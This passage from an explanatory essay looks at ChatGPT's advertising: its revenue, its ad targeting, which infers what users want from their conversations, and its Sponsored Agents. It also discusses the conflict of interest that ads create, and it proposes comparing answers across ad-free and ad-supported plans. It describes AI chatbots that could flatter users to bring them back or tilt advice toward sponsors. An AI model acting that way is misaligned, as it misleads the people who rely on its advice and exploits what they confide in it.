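The flight experiment tested what models do when an operator tells them to favour a sponsor. ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, began showing ads in February 2026, though OpenAI says it keeps them apart from the advice. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and more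 than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

OpenAI labels the ads and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says it tries to keep them out of conversations in which people are emotionally vulnerable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). However, Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what a person is looking for over several turns of conversation and uses this to select ads. A person who asks for advice often explains what she needs and what worries her, and this information is also useful for selling to her.

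If the separation holds, the conflict of interest is milder than that of the Canadian financial advisers, whose commissions depended on what they recommended. Users cannot easily check this, but one partial test would be to ask the same questions on plans with and without ads. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report, ads appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. If only the answers on the ad-supported plans consistently favoured advertisers, that would suggest the separation had failed, though the plans may differ in other ways too.

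In September 2026, OpenAI also began testing what it calls Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This is more like walking into a shop than consulting a doctor, and a user who remembers that can allow for the agent's interest, as Tonya could with the flatmate who needed her rent. But it may be harder to remember when the agent appears in the same place, and writes in much the same way, as the adviser the user was talking to a minute earlier.

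Even if OpenAI kept advertisers out of the answers, it would still have a financial reason to bring people back, since more conversations mean more places for ads. Subscriptions create a similar incentive, because people cancel services they do not enjoy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more willing to return. A company could therefore gain from flattering answers without favouring any advertiser, and a label on the ads would not warn anyone about the flattery.
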